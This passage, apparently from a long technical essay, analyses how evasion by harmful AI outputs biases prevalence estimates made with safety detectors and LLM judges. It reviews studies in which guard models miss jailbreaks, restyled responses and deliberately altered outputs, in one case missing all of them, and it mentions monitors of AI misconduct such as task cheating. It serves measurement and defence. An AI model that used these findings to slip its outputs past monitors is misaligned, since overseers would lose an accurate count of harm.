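González and colleagues add that this kind of shift would reduce to label shift if one could separately observe the subclasses, such as positive book reviews and positive electronics reviews. Evading outputs are such a subclass. Both kinds of review were already in the training set, however, whereas a developer may have no labelled examples of a new form of evasion. The experiment moved detection in both directions, since positives were harder for the classifier to recognise at one extreme and easier at the other, but evasion by definition only makes detection harder.

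They also discuss a case that is more like evasion, in which a virus mutates and the disease starts to cause different symptoms. They left such cases out of the experiments. They regard the problem as essentially unlearnable if the features, the prevalence and the relation between them can all change at once, because nothing learned from the old data would still apply.

### Does a stronger detector help?

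In the simulations by Wu and Resnick described earlier, a wrong assumption caused less error with a strong classifier, which separated the two classes well, than with a weak one, which gave many positives and negatives similar scores. For each simulation, they generated 20,000 items for a base population and 20,000 for a target population. They labelled up to 200 base items from each of ten score bands, then estimated the prevalence in the target population. They repeated the labelling and estimation 1,000 times to get confidence intervals.

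When the assumption was wrong for the data, the estimates and their intervals were:

| Wrong assumption | Classifier | True prevalence | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed calibration curve | Strong | 60.0% | 52.6% | 51.6% to 53.3% |
| Fixed calibration curve | Weak | 60.0% | 23.9% | 22.6% to 25.7% |
| Fixed class-conditional distributions | Strong | 59.7% | 63.1% | 62.5% to 64.0% |
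| Fixed class-conditional distributions | Weak | 33.4% | 98.0% | 91.8% to 100% |

A strong classifier helps because almost every item scores as clearly positive or clearly negative, so the estimate depends little on the assumption. Even so, all four intervals exclude the true value.

This result applies to evasion only if the detector is as strong on the target population as on the labelled set, as the strong classifier in these simulations was. Evasion creates outputs on which a detector is weak, however well it does on the labelled set. In the running example, t is 0.90 and f is 0.0005, which is a strong detector by most standards, but the estimate is still 27% too low.

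The estimate of prevalence improves when r, the share of evading outputs that the detector still flags, is higher. If r rises from 0.1 to 0.5, the estimate rises from 733 to 867, closer to the true figure. But suppose the developer improves the detector only on the familiar kind of output, so that t, its score on the old test set, rises from 0.90 to 0.99 while r stays at 0.1. The detector then catches 63 more harmful outputs, but the estimate gets slightly worse, falling to 730, because the developer now divides by 0.99 instead of 0.90.

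### The same correction applied to LLM judges

Researchers who compare language models often use another model, called a judge, to mark each answer as correct or incorrect, and then report the share marked correct. The judge is a detector of correct answers instead of harmful ones. It has a detection rate t on correct answers and a false-positive rate f on incorrect ones, and the raw share is biased for the reasons already given.

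Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend the adjusted count for this purpose. They state that for it to carry over from the labelled set to the test set, the judge's error rates on correct answers and on incorrect answers must be the same in both, though the share of correct answers may differ.

One simulation used a judge with t = 0.9 and f = 0.3, held the true accuracy of the test answers at 50%, and varied the accuracy of the labelled answers from 25% to 75%. The adjusted count stayed unbiased. Three other estimators that use labelled data were biased whenever the two accuracies differed, because they rely on both sets having the same share of correct answers.

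Lee and colleagues tested the correction on real data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two anonymous models answered better. They used a random tenth of the votes to measure the judge's errors and the rest to test the estimates. The correction brought the average bias towards zero for all six models, and the 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials. However, the test met the condition by design because the votes were split at random, just as Forman's test did by removing documents at random.

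Lee and colleagues defend the condition by pointing out that researchers normally use the same judge, with the same instructions, on both datasets. That keeps the judge's rule fixed, but whether the condition holds also depends on the answers being judged. They acknowledge that the length or style of answers, or the type of prompt, could affect the judge differently across datasets. They suggest measuring separate error rates for groups such as short and long answers, which can work when researchers know which feature matters and have labelled examples of each group.

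A calibration curve can also fail when the answers change. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) used one configuration of a language model to learn how a judge's scores relate to quality. They then applied that relation to four other configurations on 4,961 prompts. GPT-5 supplied the reference labels. The relation held for a near-copy of the first configuration, a premium model and a version with different instructions. For a deliberately unhelpful configuration, it overstated average quality by 0.31 on the reference scale. They call this configuration adversarial, but it did not adapt to the judge's decisions.

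*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines how badly the adjusted count can fail when a researcher measures a judge's error rates on one model's answers and uses them to correct another model's score. The resulting bias has the same form as the general error formula above, with accuracy in place of prevalence. Any mismatch in the error rates is divided by t − f, so the bias grows as the judge gets worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Suppose a new model is right 70% of the time, and the judge recognises its correct answers 10 percentage points less often than those in the labelled set. The corrected accuracy is then about 8 points too low if t − f = 0.9, 23 points too low if t − f = 0.3, and 70 points too low if t − f = 0.1.

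For a detector of rare harm, f is tiny, so t − f is small only if t is small. A low t therefore makes the estimate especially sensitive to mistakes about f. In the running example, doubling f adds about 555 nonexistent harmful outputs to the estimate, but it would add 1,000 if t were 0.50.

Fiedler also simulated comparisons between two models whose true accuracies differed by 5 points. When t − f was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, the comparison corrected using the same error rates for both models had a larger bias than the raw one, and its intervals contained the true difference less often.

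In one comparison on real questions, the estimated difference between two models had the wrong sign. Fiedler had two judges assess the reasoning of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on the biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. According to the answer key, Gemma was 76.6% accurate and Qwen 71.8%, a lead of 4.8 points for Gemma. Fiedler estimated the judges' error rates from Qwen's labelled answers alone, as a company might if it had labels for its current model but none for a challenger.

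| Estimate of Gemma's lead, in percentage points | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| True value | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Adjusted count with Qwen's error rates | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| 95% interval for the adjusted count | −49.3 to −19.4 | −34.1 to −11.7 |

The raw scores already ranked the wrong model higher, and the correction almost tripled the apparent gap with one judge and almost doubled it with the other. Mistral Large, as judge, accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's. With the judge's measured error rates, the bias formula predicts that Gemma's corrected accuracy will be about 46 points too low. The corrected accuracy was 24.4%, which is 52 points too low.

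The reversed trend described above is the same error, with two months of traffic in place of the two models. The labels come from the first month, the detection rate is lower in the second, and the adjusted count shows a clear fall when the true figure has risen. Mistakes about t mattered most for the biology answers because most of those answers were correct. For harmful outputs, mistakes about f would matter more because harm is rare.

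Even a small difference in error rates can cause this kind of mistake. On the mathematics questions, Gemma was only 0.3 points ahead of the other model, and the difference in t − f between them was small enough to be chance with either judge. Yet the adjusted count put Gemma behind by 8.9 points with one judge and 5.7 with the other, and both intervals excluded zero. Finding no significant change in a detector's error rates therefore doesn't show that the old rates are safe to use, particularly if the developer wants to detect a small change in prevalence.

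Fiedler also tried the adjusted count with error rates measured separately on each model's own answers. In biology, with Mistral Large as the judge, this removed the confident wrong conclusion, but the interval for Gemma's lead ran from −63.5 to +52.8 points. For Gemma, t − f was only 0.09, meaning the judge could barely tell its correct answers from its incorrect ones. When the two rates are that close, the adjusted count is too imprecise to use, even with labels from the right population.

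## How much do detectors of AI harm miss when the outputs change?

The size of the undercount depends on how far the detection rate in deployment, t′, falls below the measured rate, t. Several research groups have tested detectors of harmful AI content on material unlike their training data. The detection rate did not fall for some detectors, but one detector missed every harmful output.

### Ten months of jailbreaks

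Drift alone cost relatively little in the 2023 jailbreak dataset that Piet and colleagues built. The miss rate of their fixed detector, a small language model trained on the first month's human labels, rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the following nine months, with a false-positive rate of about 0.1%. A developer who went on using the original detection rate would arrive at

(0.945 − 0.001)/(0.998 − 0.001) ≈ 0.947

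of the true prevalence, an undercount of about 5%.

The same drift causes a much larger error in an estimate of what gets past a filter. Of every 1,000 jailbreaks at the end of the period, 55 would get through, but the developer would estimate 947 jailbreaks in total, multiply by the old miss rate of 0.2%, and report that about two got through.

Piet and colleagues then retrained the detector every week without new human labels. Each week's detector labelled the new prompts, and the researchers used those labels to train the next week's detector. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, this cut the average miss rate from 4.2% to 0.3%, as low as when they retrained on human labels for every prompt.

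The method works when jailbreaks change slowly enough for last week's detector to label nearly all of this week's correctly. The dataset probably helped, since about 3,000 of its 3,900 jailbreaks come from only 76 templates, which the researchers combined with different harmful requests. When the detector started with one week of human labels instead of a month, self-labelling caught 97.5% of jailbreaks at a 1% false-positive rate, slightly fewer than the 98.0% caught without retraining.

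After retraining, the developer also doesn't know t′. Piet and colleagues could calculate the miss rate because they had reliable labels for the whole dataset. A developer with only the detector's labels would count every miss as a harmless prompt.

The retrained detector did much worse on two kinds of machine-generated jailbreak that were absent from the dataset. Among those that produced harmful outputs, it caught 10% of the first kind and 14% of the second. If such jailbreaks made up a tenth of the total and the detector caught 12% of them, the undercount would be about 9%, larger than the undercount that nine months of drift produced. A separate method, which checks whether a suspicious prompt also gets a model to answer other harmful requests, caught 51% of the first kind and 79% of the second. It needed no training, but it missed more of the ordinary jailbreaks.

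Piet and colleagues assume that attackers do not adapt to the detector, so the rise to 5.5% excludes the effect of users and developers repeatedly adapting to each other. Their detector also classifies prompts instead of outputs. Of the jailbreaks that the retrained version missed, 43% did not produce a harmful response, so the miss rate for prompts can't simply be used as the miss rate for harmful outputs.

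### A change of style

A detector can miss much more harm when only the presentation of harmful content changes. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) took 100 model responses from a jailbreak benchmark, 50 of which a majority of three annotators had labelled harmful. They had a language model rewrite the responses in other styles and collected new human labels, which matched the old ones in at least 99% of cases. The rewriting therefore changed the style of the responses but almost never changed whether people judged them harmful.

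They tested four openly available judges. The largest losses came when the responses took the form of a story:

| Judge | Miss rate, original | Miss rate, story | Resulting undercount |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 36% | 27% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 40% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 10% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | None (2% too high) |

The last column assumes that every harmful output changes style and that false positives are negligible. ShieldGemma has the largest undercount, even though the HarmBench classifier's miss rate rose more, because the error depends on the ratio of t′ to t. In the running example, a rise of 24 percentage points in the miss rate lowers the detection rate from 0.90 to 0.66, which produced the estimate of 733 instead of 1,000.

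Other styles mattered less. Turning the responses into bulleted lists changed each judge's miss rate by at most two percentage points. A formal news style raised the HarmBench classifier's miss rate by 12 points, but the other judges' by at most two. There were only 50 harmful responses, so each one accounts for two points, and WildGuard's rise from 2% to 12% means it missed five more responses.

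In the experiment, the judges wrongly flagged between 10% and 22% of the original safe responses. The HarmBench classifier's false positive rate fell from 22% to 14% in the story style. If one in 1,000 outputs were harmful, a change of that size would far outweigh any signal from the harmful outputs and push the adjusted count well below zero. Responses to ordinary requests may cause fewer false flags than safe responses from a jailbreak benchmark, but a developer would need to measure that.

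Eiras and colleagues also altered outputs specifically to mislead the judges, while keeping the harmful content. In their main comparison, the highest miss rate was 100% for WildGuard, 90% for ShieldGemma, 28% for Llama Guard 3 and 24% for the HarmBench classifier. A stronger version of one alteration raised the HarmBench classifier's miss rate to 94%. WildGuard had missed the fewest harmful responses before any alteration, so a low miss rate on the labelled set does not guarantee a low one under evasion.

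Eiras and colleagues show that complete evasion of a respected judge is possible, but their experiment can't show how many users achieve it.

### Judges near chance

*Know Thy Judge* changes one thing at a time, while *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) changes the attack, the model under attack and the topic together. The researchers used five attack methods to put 100 harmful requests to four open-weight models, then compared four judges' verdicts on the outputs with human labels. On a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs, the judges' accuracy was often close to 50%. The HarmBench classifier, for example, was 45% accurate on one model's answers to unaltered harmful requests and 58% accurate on another's. Changing the threshold at which a judge flags an output didn't solve the problem.

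On such a balanced set, accuracy is the average of t and 1 − f. An accuracy of 50% therefore means that t equals f, which leaves the adjusted count undefined because it divides by t − f. One judge's overall accuracy of 54% corresponds to a t − f of only 0.08.

These figures apply only to outputs that another judge had already flagged. Most attack attempts produce a refusal or something irrelevant, so the researchers saved effort by having people label only the flagged outputs. The harmless outputs left in the set are therefore the hardest to classify, and the set contains none of the harmful outputs that judge missed.

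The effect can be large. Suppose a first judge flags 90 of 100 harmful outputs and 300 of 9,900 harmless ones, and people label only those 390. A second judge flags 80% of the 90, 80% of the 300, and nothing else. On the labeled outputs, it separates harmful from harmless no better than chance. But over all 10,000, its detection rate is 0.72 and its false-positive rate is 0.024, so its flags still help estimate prevalence. The near-chance accuracy in *A Coin Flip for Safety* is therefore compatible with quite different values of t′, and the study doesn't report an overall miss rate.

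The paper mainly documents the effects of false flags. One attack appeared the most successful but ranked last once the researchers multiplied its success rate by the share of flags that were correct. That correction helps compare attacks, but it can't add unflagged harmful outputs back to the count.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* gives the number of labels as both 6,642 and 6,442. The first is probably right, since the two batches of labels (2,370 and 4,272) add up to it and the ICML conference's abstract of the paper has the same number. The paper also gives 1,437 harmful outputs as 78% of the total and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, but the correct figures for those counts are 22% and 78%. The researchers report that the more harmful the rating, the less often it was given, which fits the counts and suggests that the percentages are swapped.

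Adding more judges may not help much, because judges make some of the same mistakes. One judge's accuracy fell from 54% to 17% on outputs that all the other judges got wrong. So when two detectors agree, a developer can't conclude that both are right.

### Confident mistakes

If a detector gave middling scores to the harmful outputs it missed, reviewers would at least know where to look for them. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied whether such scores can be trusted in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*. A guard model is a language model that classifies prompts or outputs as safe or unsafe. It is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often items are harmful, so that, for instance, 20% of the items it rates 20% likely to be harmful are harmful. According to the summary in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Liu and colleagues found that guard models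 tend to be overconfident, and that their calibration gets worse under jailbreaks and on responses from different models.

This matters to a developer who estimates prevalence by averaging probabilities instead of counting flags. If 300 harmful outputs that evade the detector each receive a 1% probability of harm, they add three to the estimate instead of 300. Experts who read only the outputs the detector is unsure about wouldn't find them either. Adjusting the probabilities using old labelled data may not help, because Liu and colleagues found that the relation between score and harm deteriorates.

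### Detectors still in use

Several of the detectors in these experiments are old for the field, but researchers still rely on them. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that 39 used specialised classifiers, most often one from the Llama Guard family. Their own tests included Llama Guard 3, the HarmBench classifier and OpenAI's moderation tool. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) uses PromptGuard, Llama Guard 4 and OpenAI's tool for comparison. These are all research uses, and the detectors that companies run on their own traffic may be better or worse.

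*GuardrailAgent* reports false-positive rates on harmless data of 2.2% for OpenAI's tool, 0.6% for PromptGuard and 0.1% for Llama Guard 4. In the running example, even a 0.1% rate would produce about as many false flags as there are harmful outputs.

Wan and colleagues labeled the outputs that detectors had passed as harmless, so their data include misses as well as false flags. One annotator read all 1,040 responses that two Llama models gave under one attack method, and judged 48 harmful. Of those 48, Llama Guard 3 missed 3, the HarmBench classifier missed 21, and OpenAI's tool missed 35.

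The HarmBench classifier missed five of 22 harmful responses from Llama 2 but 16 of 26 from Llama 3. It flagged ten of Llama 3's 520 responses. A developer who corrected that count with error rates measured on Llama 2 would have estimated about five harmful responses, when the annotator found 26. The lower detection rate alone would have halved the estimate. The rest of the error arises because the classifier wrongly flagged six of Llama 2's responses but none of Llama 3's.

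Some of these misses reflect disagreement about what counts as harm. Of the 16 responses the classifier missed, 14 answered requests for misinformation, such as fake news, and some of those can pass as parody. OpenAI's tool has no category for misinformation, and 23 of its 35 misses were misinformation. A single person assigned the labels, and Wan and colleagues treat them as one reference point rather than the truth. Still, if a developer's policy covers misinformation and its detector doesn't, its estimate of how often harm occurs will be too low.

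Young (2025) tested ten guard models in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* and found larger losses on new prompts. Qwen3Guard, the most accurate model overall, correctly classified 91.0% of prompts from public datasets but only 33.8% of 145 prompts that Young created for the study. Ten of those 145 were harmless, so its detection rate on the 135 harmful prompts was between 29% and 36%. The accuracy of IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 fell by only 6.5 percentage points. Young suspects that some models had seen the public prompts in training. If so, t was too high from the start, and the estimate would be too low even if no user evaded detection.

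The same family of detectors can catch nearly all harmful content in one test and miss most of it in another. Llama Guard 3 caught 45 of 48 harmful responses in a test by Wan and colleagues and 48 of 50 in one by Eiras and colleagues. In Young's test, the Llama Guard models flagged between 4.5% and 21.8% of harmful prompts. Classifying a prompt is a different task from classifying a response, and each study used its own instructions and examples. A published detection rate therefore can't replace one that a developer measures on its own outputs.

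Detectors can also miss most of the harmful responses from newer models. In *Who Judges the Judges?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran seven safety judges on 37,660 Chinese responses from four models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2.5. They had altered most of the requests in one of 21 ways. The judges caught between 0.67% and 13.81% of the harmful responses for one kind of alteration, and between 1.33% and 26.43% for another. The reference labels came from agreement among several models, and experts checked samples. If the labelling models missed some of the same harmful responses as the judges, the true detection rates were even lower.

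Training a detector on more examples of known misconduct may raise t without raising r, the share of evading outputs that the detector flags. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied monitors that look for misconduct by AI systems themselves, such as cheating on a task. One monitor, trained on 153,581 examples, improved mainly on misconduct similar to those examples. The previous section's example of a detector that improves only on familiar outputs, and so makes the estimate slightly worse, is therefore realistic.

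General-purpose language models missed a much smaller share of harmful responses in two other tests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 19 of 240, or 7.9%, in *Robustness of Vision Language Models Against Split-Image Harmful Input Attacks* (2026). *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) compares AI agents with and without a memory of earlier tasks. Claude Sonnet 3.5 missed four of 83 unsafe responses from agents without memory and two of 177 from agents with it.

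In the memory experiment, Claude's main error was flagging safe responses as unsafe. It wrongly flagged 35 of 772 safe responses from agents without memory, but 112 of 678 from agents with memory. Applying the error rates from agents without memory to those with memory would therefore give an adjusted count of 32% unsafe responses, about half again as high as the 21% the human annotator found. The estimate would be too high because Claude raised many more false alarms when the outputs changed and missed hardly any unsafe responses.

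### From test results to a deployment rate

Most of these experiments measure r, not t′. Eiras and colleagues turned every harmful response into a story, so the HarmBench classifier's 64% detection rate covers only altered responses. In deployment, altered and familiar outputs would occur together, so t′ also depends on the evading share e. None of these studies measures e in a company's traffic.

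For the running example, with t = 0.90 and 1,000 harmful outputs per million, the estimate would be:

| Evading share, e | r = 0.66 | r = 0.12 | r = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 987 | 957 | 950 |
| 30% | 920 | 740 | 700 |
| 60% | 840 | 480 | 400 |

The first value of r is 0.90 reduced by the worst effect of style, the second is typical for the unfamiliar jailbreaks that Piet and colleagues tried, and the third corresponds to complete evasion.

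Most harmful outputs could evade the detector even if most users don't try to evade it, because e is a share of harmful outputs, not of users or requests, and models refuse many plain requests for harm. In the Chinese data, 0.93% to 3.35% of responses to unaltered requests were unsafe, depending on the model, compared with 11.68% to 30.05% for altered ones. Suppose that users alter one in ten risky requests, and that the model responds unsafely to 20% of altered requests and 2% of unaltered ones. Altered requests then account for 53% of the unsafe responses. If the alterations also hide these responses from the detector, this tenth of requests causes it to miss more than half of the unsafe responses.

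For a detector that scores 0.90 on its labelled set, the evidence is compatible with a t′ of about 0.85 if outputs only drift as the 2023 jailbreaks did, and with 0.4 or less if most harmful outputs take forms the detector hasn't learned. For a single kind of harm whose perpetrators all evade detection, t′ could be close to zero. A detector that handles a change well, as Llama Guard 3 did with the change of style, may score as high as before.

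The tests can't narrow this range for a real system because researchers chose the mix of outputs in each one. Piet and colleagues approximated popularity from votes on a website. Young wrote the new prompts, and the Chinese dataset contains no requests from user conversations or company logs. *A Coin Flip for Safety* left out proprietary models, partly because sending harmful requests often got the researchers' accounts suspended.

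Reading every output, as Wan and colleagues did, would give t′ directly, but almost one in 20 of the 1,040 responses they read was harmful. At the running example's prevalence of one in 1,000, an expert would have to read about 48,000 outputs to find as many harmful ones.

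## Can the change be detected without new labels?

Labelling deployment outputs is slow when only one in 1,000 is harmful, so a developer would rather detect the change using the old labelled set and the millions of unlabelled outputs it already has. Some kinds of evasion leave traces in the unlabelled outputs, but others produce data that fit label shift perfectly, so no test using only these data can detect them.

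### Evasion that fits the assumption

Write H for the distribution of features among harmless outputs, K for the distribution among familiar harmful outputs, and E for the distribution among evading ones. The features of deployment outputs then follow the mixture

(1 − π)H + π(1 − e)K + πeE.

The developer knows H and K from the labelled set and can observe the mixture as a whole, but knows neither E nor the shares. Suppose E = H, so that evading outputs have the same features as harmless ones. The first and last terms then merge, which leaves

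[1 − π(1 − e)]H + π(1 − e)K.

Label shift would produce exactly this mixture if the prevalence were π(1 − e). In the running example, that is 0.001 × 0.7, so the adjusted count converges to 700 harmful outputs per million and the label-shift model fits the data perfectly. The same data could come from 700 harmful outputs per million with no evasion, 1,000 with 30% evasion or 7,000 with 90% evasion.

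Prevalence is not identified here, in the statistical sense that the distribution of the observable data does not determine its value. Tasche (2023), in *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation*, calls the general problem ill-posed, because the features alone cannot distinguish between joint distributions of features and labels that imply the same distribution of features.

The evading outputs don't have to look exactly like harmless ones. Suppose a fraction b of them look like familiar harmful outputs and the rest look harmless, so that E = (1 − b)H + bK. The deployment data are again a mixture of H and K, with an apparent prevalence of

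π[1 − e(1 − b)].

In the running example, the detector flags 10% of evading outputs, as it would if b were about 0.11. The formula then gives 733, the same estimate as before. A developer who has only yes-or-no flags cannot detect the problem this way, because the flags give only one number, q, and for any q between f and t, some prevalence would produce exactly that q.

Even a good collection of evading outputs might not be enough to estimate how common they are. The 2025 paper *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification* treats deployment data as a mixture of classes and requires the classes' distributions to be linearly independent, which rules out a class that is a blend of the others. If the distribution of evading outputs is such a blend, a developer who knew it perfectly still couldn't work out the evading share from unlabelled outputs.

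Whether the change can be detected depends on which features the developer uses. An expert can tell an evading output from a harmless one by reading it, so the full texts must differ, but a detector's score reduces each text to one number and may lose the difference. Using more of the text makes an exact match less likely, but it also creates a difficulty, because unlabelled data can show that a group of outputs is new but not that it is harmful. Both the hospital in the earlier example and a new kind of fraud would produce a new group of outputs. *Supervised Contamination Detection, with Flow Cytometry Application* (2024) makes the general point that, without samples of the contaminating class, detecting contamination reduces to two-sample testing, which checks only whether two sets of data come from the same distribution.

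Covariate shift is even harder to refute, because it allows the mix of features to change in any way, as long as the labelled set covers the features that occur. Data that fit label shift therefore fit covariate shift too. Earlier, the two assumptions gave figures of 733 and 846 for the same flags, and those flags don't show that both figures are wrong.

### Comparing thresholds

A developer who has scores, and not just flags, can compare adjusted counts at different thresholds. Each threshold defines a separate detector with its own t and f, but under label shift they all give the same adjusted count apart from sampling noise. This follows from a result by Vaz and colleagues, who replace the flag with any function g of the features. Their estimate is the average of g in deployment minus its average among labelled harmless outputs, divided by the difference between its averages in the two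 labelled classes. Under label shift, this estimate is consistent for any g whose average differs between the two classes, so the developer could also compare estimates based on average scores or on two different detectors.

In the running example, suppose that evading outputs tend to score lower than familiar harmful ones. Leaving out false positives, three thresholds might give:

| Threshold | t | r | Familiar outputs flagged | Evading outputs flagged | Estimate |
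|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.70 | 0.02 | 490 | 6 | 709 |
| Usual | 0.90 | 0.10 | 630 | 30 | 733 |
| Lenient | 0.95 | 0.50 | 665 | 150 | 858 |

The estimates differ by far more than chance could explain in a million outputs, so the assumption has failed. The lenient threshold gives the estimate closest to the true 1,000 here because it catches half of the evading outputs. But the developer can't rely on the lenient estimate being the most accurate, because new harmless traffic with middling scores would also raise it.

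Estimates that agree across thresholds do not rule out evasion. Without false positives, each estimate equals π[(1 − e) + e × r/t], so the estimates agree whenever r/t is the same at every threshold. If the detector flagged evading outputs half as often as familiar ones at each threshold, all three estimates would be 850.

False positives make the check much weaker. Suppose the lenient threshold flags 1% of harmless outputs, or about 10,000 per million, alongside the 815 harmful ones. If the developer measured that 1% on 100,000 labelled harmless outputs, sampling error in that rate alone would give the lenient estimate a standard error of about 335, more than twice the gap of 149 between the strict and lenient estimates. Experts could remove the false positives by reading every flagged output, but that would require about 10,800 new labels for every million outputs screened.

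### Formal tests of label shift

Vaz and colleagues turn this idea into a test that uses all the scores. They find the mixture of scores from labelled harmful and harmless examples that best matches the deployment scores, then measure the remaining gap. One measure is the Kolmogorov distance, the largest vertical gap between two cumulative distribution curves. They then simulate many datasets in which label shift holds and count how often chance alone produces a gap at least that large.

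In simulations, the test raised false alarms at the intended rate of 5% and usually detected a change in one class. But it could fail when one class came to score like the other. In one scenario, labelled negatives had scores centred on 0 and labelled positives had scores centred on 2. In deployment, 60% of items were positive and still centred on 2, while the centre for the negatives moved. When it reached 2, all deployment scores looked like those of labelled positives. The data then fitted label shift with a prevalence of 100%, so the test could not detect that the negatives had changed. Evasion can cause the same problem in reverse, by making harmful outputs score like harmless ones.

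Rarity also makes the change hard to detect. In the running example, 300 evading outputs per million can move the cumulative curve by at most 0.0003. With 100,000 labelled harmless outputs, sampling noise in the labelled curve alone produces gaps of up to about 0.0043 in 19 cases out of 20, which is 14 times as large. Screening more deployment outputs doesn't reduce this noise.

A better-known test, from Lipton, Wang and Smola's *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018), checks whether prevalence has changed by comparing a classifier's outputs on labelled data with its outputs in deployment. If label shift holds and the classifier carries some information about the class, the two distributions of outputs are equal if and only if prevalence hasn't changed. As Vaz and colleagues point out, such a test assumes label shift instead of checking it. If 300 harmful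 outputs per million began to evade the detector, the test would very probably detect the fall in flags over a million outputs in each period, and the developer would mistake it for a fall in harm.

Two-sample tests become much harder as the number of dimensions grows, so it is easier to compare one-dimensional outputs than full texts or images. In experiments on handwritten digits, Lipton and colleagues removed a share of the images of one digit from the training and validation data. When they removed half, their test detected the change more often than a kernel test, which is a general method for comparing the images themselves.

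The paper's appendix describes a check of label shift itself. The developer estimates prevalence, reweights the labelled outputs to match it, and compares their average features with those of deployment outputs. In the running example, the developer mixes labelled outputs at a rate of 733 harmful outputs per million and checks whether the mixture resembles real traffic. If label shift is a good approximation, any difference should be about as large as the statistical error. Because the comparison can include features that the score ignores, it may expose evading outputs that the threshold check misses. However, new harmless traffic can also produce a difference, and the check can't detect E if E is a blend of H and K in the chosen features.

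Polo, Izbicki and colleagues (2022), in *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics*, offer separate tests for changes in the features, the labels, the features within each class, and the labels given the features. For label shift, the relevant test is the one for features within each class. It starts from a classifier trained to tell which dataset an item came from, given its features and label. The classifier's probabilities yield an estimate of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. The divergences satisfy

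total change = change in labels + change in features within classes,

so subtracting the change in labels leaves the quantity that label shift requires to be zero. To see whether chance could explain the remainder, the researchers repeatedly shuffle which dataset each item belongs to, separately within each class.

This test needs labels from deployment, so it doesn't solve the developer's problem. At a prevalence of one in 1,000, a sample of 1,000 labelled outputs would contain only about one harmful output, which leaves almost nothing to shuffle. The measure also weights each class by its share of deployment data, so a complete change in the harmful class would count about a thousandth as much as the same change in the harmless class. Without deployment labels, Polo and colleagues can test only whether the features as a whole have changed, which could result from evasion, a real change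 in prevalence or a new group of harmless users.

*Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (2026) tests a correction chosen in advance against labelled outcomes as they arrive. The test can confirm that the correction is consistent with those outcomes, but it doesn't estimate how large the shift is.

### Allowing for one new class

A developer can instead add a class for outputs that the old classes don't explain. *Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift* (Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton, 2022) studies this case. Known classes may become more or less common but must keep the same features, and one class with no labelled examples may appear. For example, a new disease such as COVID-19 may appear among patients with familiar diseases. For an AI system, the known classes would be harmless outputs and familiar harmful ones, and the new class would be outputs that evade the detector.

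The share of the new class is identified only under certain conditions. A necessary one, weak positivity, requires a region of the feature space where the new class never appears and where the known classes have distinguishable distributions. Garg and colleagues prove that this isn't sufficient, with an example in which two such regions give different answers. Either of two stronger conditions is enough:

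- Strong positivity requires each known class to have some features that no other class shares, including the new one.
- Separability requires the new class to share no features with any known class, and the known classes to remain distinguishable from one another.

Separability is unlikely under evasion, since evading outputs escape detection by resembling harmless ones. Strong positivity is more plausible, since some kinds of output, such as recipes, might always be harmless and unlike any evading output. If recipes make up 40% of labelled harmless outputs and 39.96% of deployment outputs, then harmless outputs make up 39.96/40, or 99.9%, of deployment. The remaining 0.1% is harmful, and subtracting the 0.07% that are familiar harmful outputs leaves 0.03%, the correct share of evading ones.

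However, this calculation needs to be very precise. In a sample of a million outputs, chance variation in the number of recipes gives the estimate a standard error of about 1,200 per million, four times the 300 evading outputs it is meant to find. Even a small real change in what people ask for would cause a larger error. If recipes fell from 40% to 39.9% of harmless traffic, the estimate would be too high by about 2,500 evading outputs.

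This example estimates each known class's share separately and subtracts the total from one. Garg and colleagues found that this approach works badly with many classes because the errors accumulate. Their method, PULSE, first estimates the known classes' shares relative to one another and resamples the labelled data to match. It then treats the resampled data as a single known class and estimates how much of the deployment data that class can account for. This last step relies on finding a range of classifier scores where almost every item belongs to the known class.

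PULSE was tested on seven datasets of images, text and biological data, with the labels of some classes hidden to create the new class. The new class made up between 22% and 64% of the deployment data, and PULSE's average error in estimating its share ranged from 0.8 to 7.8 percentage points. The simpler subtraction method had errors of 3.6 to 39.4 points. PULSE is accurate enough to be useful for the new classes in these experiments, but even its smallest average error, 0.8 points, corresponds to 8,000 outputs per million, about 27 times the number of evading outputs in the running example. The new classes were also ordinary categories that nobody had altered to resemble the old ones.

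If some evading outputs look exactly like harmless ones, the data are consistent with several sizes for the new class. *Nonparametric semi-supervised learning of class proportions* (2016) chooses the largest share for the known component that is consistent with the data. Applied to evasion, this rule counts every harmless-looking evading output as harmless, so it gives the smallest possible new class. The new class may also include new harmless traffic, such as the hospital's questions.

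### How much traffic would reveal the change?

The developer's task is easier if evading outputs cluster together. Suppose all 300 fall in a region of the feature space that normally holds 1% of harmless traffic, such as stories about a particular kind of crime. Evasion then raises the region's share from about 1% to 1.03%. Suppose too that the developer has chosen the region in advance and knows its usual share exactly. To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the developer needs about

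[1.96 × √(0.01 × 0.99) + 0.84 × √(0.0103 × 0.9897)]² / 0.0003² ≈ 870,000

outputs. The number depends strongly on how much harmless traffic the region contains:

| Region's usual share of traffic | Approximate outputs needed to detect 300 extra per million |
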